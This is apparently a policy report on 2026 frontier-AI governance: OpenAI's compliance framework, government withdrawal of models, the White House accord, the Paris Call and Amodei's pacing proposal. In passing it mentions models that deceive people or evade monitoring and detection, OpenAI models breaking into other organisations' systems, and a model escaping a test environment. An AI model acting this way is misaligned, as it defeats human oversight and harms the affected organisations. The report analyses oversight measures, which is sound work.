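The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the EU Code's four main risks, which resembles the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped from the framework a year earlier. Its scale for loss of control also covers models that deceive people or evade monitoring. These abilities have no High or Critical level of their own in the framework. A model reaches the second of the scale's three tiers if it performs like a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test. But OpenAI calls most of this scale "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation.

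The cybersecurity tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, so one test result can count under both frameworks, but the consequences differ. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve further development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. The legal document does not repeat OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, which would put it at the greatest disadvantage in a race. That promise remains in the other framework, which OpenAI doesn't present as its legal one.

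OpenAI gives reasonable grounds for the separation. It says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and needs definitions that don't depend on the law's computing thresholds. Companies would probably also make fewer ambitious promises if they could be fined for breaking them. In December 2025, Anthropic similarly published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

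The wider promises could still have some legal force despite the separation. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI ignored the Preparedness Framework while publicly claiming to follow it, California might have a case. The legal document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework that details how OpenAI decides on deployments, so a lawyer could argue that the two documents are connected. No court has ruled on either point.

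### Washington's control over releases

The US government influenced releases in 2026 more directly than any of these laws did, and it did so without a new statute. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

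Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. Here the government used them to take a product off the market. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer, and Anthropic didn't choose when they came back.

The legal site Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in October. A developer doesn't formally need permission to launch, but the government can order a withdrawal days afterward, so the developer has a strong reason to offer early access and agree to any limits officials request. A company preparing an expensive launch may treat those requests as conditions of release.

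The administration denies that it has created a licence, and the June order states that it imposes no licensing requirement. This is formally correct, since developers don't have to apply for approval and no statute forbids them to release a model without it. Officials could also say that they intervened in particular cases under powers they already had.

Lawfare better describes how the system works in practice, but a proper licensing system would have some advantages over the current one. Applicants would normally know the standard, the deadline and how to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Developers therefore can't tell in advance what would get their next model withdrawn, or whether officials would treat them the same way as their rivals. That uncertainty may make companies more careful,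 but it could also give them a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they agreed frontier developers should have:

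1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

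The first layer covers training, which many of the companies' frameworks barely address, and responds directly to that summer's incidents. The fourth lets auditors reach directors without going through the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI already did, or had promised, much of this. xAI and Meta, which had published less about their internal checks, have more to do.

But the accord contains no deadlines, penalties, or new regulatory requirements. It also has no capability thresholds, so it doesn't specify when a company should stop. The Seoul commitments at least included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were too high. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

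The same day, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns, which executives dismissed, months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The accord's second layer would have provided a formal channel for such warnings, and the fourth might have brought them to the board, but neither would have required OpenAI to stop.

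Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both views fit the text, because the companies accept that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but don't say when. Amodei has also praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may prove more useful than the accord if both governments use it.

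### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, noted that the signatories had set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

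Shared alerts are the best part of the Call. If one developer reports that its model escaped from a test environment, the others can check for the same weakness without giving up any lead. On this point, the White House accord only commits its signatories to meet regularly and work out common standards. The accord is firmer than the Call on auditing, because its outside check is not qualified by "where appropriate."

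OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. The US and Chinese governments did not join the Call, so it can't bind the two countries whose developers are most likely to race each other. A company takes on little extra risk by signing both, since neither agreement lets anyone punish a company for breaking it.

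### Amodei's draft of a pacing law

By the autumn, the leading developers were asking for more than this. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
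- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit these outsiders, much as banks admit supervisors.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

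Unlike SB 53, this law would have the government set or approve some of the thresholds and give someone outside the company a veto. It would also apply to training and internal use, where most of the developers' own promises are weakest. Amodei would keep existing liability rules alongside it, so a company that complied could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with keeping those rules and adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

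The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, and its staff can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

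Researchers keep working with the previous model during a wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 3 days of work at the old speed during a 14-day wait and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If it would double their speed, they lose the full 14 or 90 days. The rule therefore has little effect when AI contributes little to research, and it slows research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

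The length of the wait also has to suit the pace of development. Sixty-nine days passed between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A 14-day wait is about a fifth of that interval, while a 90-day wait is longer than the interval itself. If Anthropic finished models at similar intervals, a 90-day wait would mean it had a new model before it could use the last one for research. That restriction helps explain why a company would accept such a wait only if its rivals had to accept it too.

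Enforcement would be difficult because somebody would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and whether a particular project is safety work or capability work. A tool that finds errors in code, for example, could serve both. Embedded evaluators, the third part of Amodei's proposal, could watch how staff use a new model day by day, so the fourth part may not work without them.

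AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. The group earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks that starting at home may be better. This would let the US test its rules before asking China to accept similar ones, but it would restrict American companies first.

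### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI asked for mandatory, capability-based federal rules on 9 September, almost three months before Amodei's outline. Lehane called for common testing and independent assessment, clear incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI said it had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It also endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. It acknowledged that it had reconsidered its position on some of them.

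OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for industry-wide limits on AI abilities, with a safety check at each limit. This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but OpenAI has not proposed a fixed waiting period.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's article, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes has a point, because OpenAI says the limits should evolve and hasn't given a number for the first one. OpenAI does refer to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way of tracking progress. A regulator could in principle set a perplexity threshold, though how well a model predicts text is only an indirect guide to how dangerous it is.

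### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models for their own use can't.

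The argument would be strong against a law that covered those businesses, but Amodei's outline and OpenAI's request are both limited to companies near the frontier. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A hospital that customises a small model would fall well outside all three. Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that small models people can download and alter may be dangerous enough to need their own rules.

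Legal rules could still favor today's leading companies. A new company that caught up with them would face testing, audits and waiting periods that they did not face while they were catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have more influence than anyone else on how regulators define dangerous capabilities, because they have most of the data. If lawmakers dropped the rules, the same companies would set their own. Lawmakers could instead reduce both problems by paying for independent testing and publishing the thresholds.

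### State laws or one national rule

The developers' requests could also weaken existing laws. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. That could suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and could halt the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin.

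A single national rule would be simpler to follow and would give a company in Texas the same duties as one in California, but it makes sense only if it is at least as strong as the state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes this position and adds that transparency, the basis of the state laws, is no longer enough. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

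OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards until they have created a national standard in practice, and Congress then writes it into law. This has already worked to some extent, since New York and Illinois followed California. But the states have mostly copied requirements to publish and report, and none of the three states gives an official the power to delay a training run. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that Congress had passed no new AI laws since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.
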